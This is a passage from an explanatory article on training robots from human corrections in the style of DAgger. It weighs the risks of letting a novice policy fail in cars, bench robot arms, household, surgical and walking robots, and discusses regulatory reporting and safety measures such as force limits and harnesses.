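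The California DMV proposed replacing these reports with other measures in 2026. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, more collision reports and the distance driven. The department can also restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or driving in bad weather. Hard braking is a better sign of danger than a takeover, which may only correct a wrong turn. But if a driver avoids a crash by steering, such data may not record it. For research on training from takeovers, the most useful figure would be the number of takeovers that prevented a collision, per mile and for each software version.

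### Arms and household robots

The gap in DAgger's guarantee is mostly an inconvenience for a robot arm at a workbench. If the arm drops a block, someone can pick it up. The arm can wait for the operator, and nobody else needs to be within reach. Developers can therefore let the novice fail far more often than carmakers can.

In the real-robot experiments in *Reward-DAgger*, Li and colleagues had an operator correct their vision-language-action model, π0.5, by remote control. Their success rates imply that the arm would have failed without help in 41 of 80 rollouts before any corrections, and in 29 after two rounds of correction. The arm worked at a bench, so those failures would have meant misplaced blocks, markers, bread and towels.

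Such results also come from tasks where mistakes can be corrected. For their simulated training experiments, Li and colleagues chose four tasks on which the expert, itself a trained policy, could consistently recover from the novice's common failures. These tasks have a low recoverability constant u in DAgger's theorem. The results don't show how well the method would work if a wrong movement broke the object.

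A correction also shows the novice what to do but not why it failed. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot may have had an outdated estimate of the cup's position, chosen an unsuitable grasp or moved too late. More demonstrations of good grasps might fix the choice of grasp, but not a delay caused by a slow computer. Developers who log only takeovers may therefore collect many corrections for a fault that training can't remove.

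The same arm becomes more dangerous in a home. A dropped glass can't be put back together, and a child may reach into the robot's path. An operator watching through a camera may miss a person standing outside its view. Slow movements and limits on force, like those in the safety filter of Römer and colleagues, help with the third test because they give the operator more time to take over and reduce the harm if the takeover comes late.

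Failure is also harder to recognise in household tasks. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot may complete all the movements of washing a cup and still leave it dirty. A supervisor who intervenes only when a movement looks wrong will not correct that error, and the novice may learn from the rollout as if it had succeeded.

### Surgical and walking robots

Surgery does badly on all four tests. A surgeon can stop an instrument but can't undo a cut, and the patient bears the consequences. Living tissue also bleeds, stretches and varies between people, which makes it hard to simulate. The first rounds of correction should therefore use artificial models or tissue outside a living body, where a wrong cut harms no one. Good results there would not show how a novice policy handles bleeding or breathing, so a surgeon would still need to closely supervise the move to patients.

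For walking robots, the fourth test is usually decisive. A fall can damage the robot, and a person can rarely react fast enough to prevent it. But simulators reproduce rigid-body motion fairly well, so most of the falls can happen in simulation, as they did for the robots that Laskey, Park, Pua and their colleagues trained.

For the first runs on hardware, a harness that catches the robot would make it easy to reset after a failed rollout. The harness should stay slack until the robot falls, because pulling on the body would change how the robot moves.
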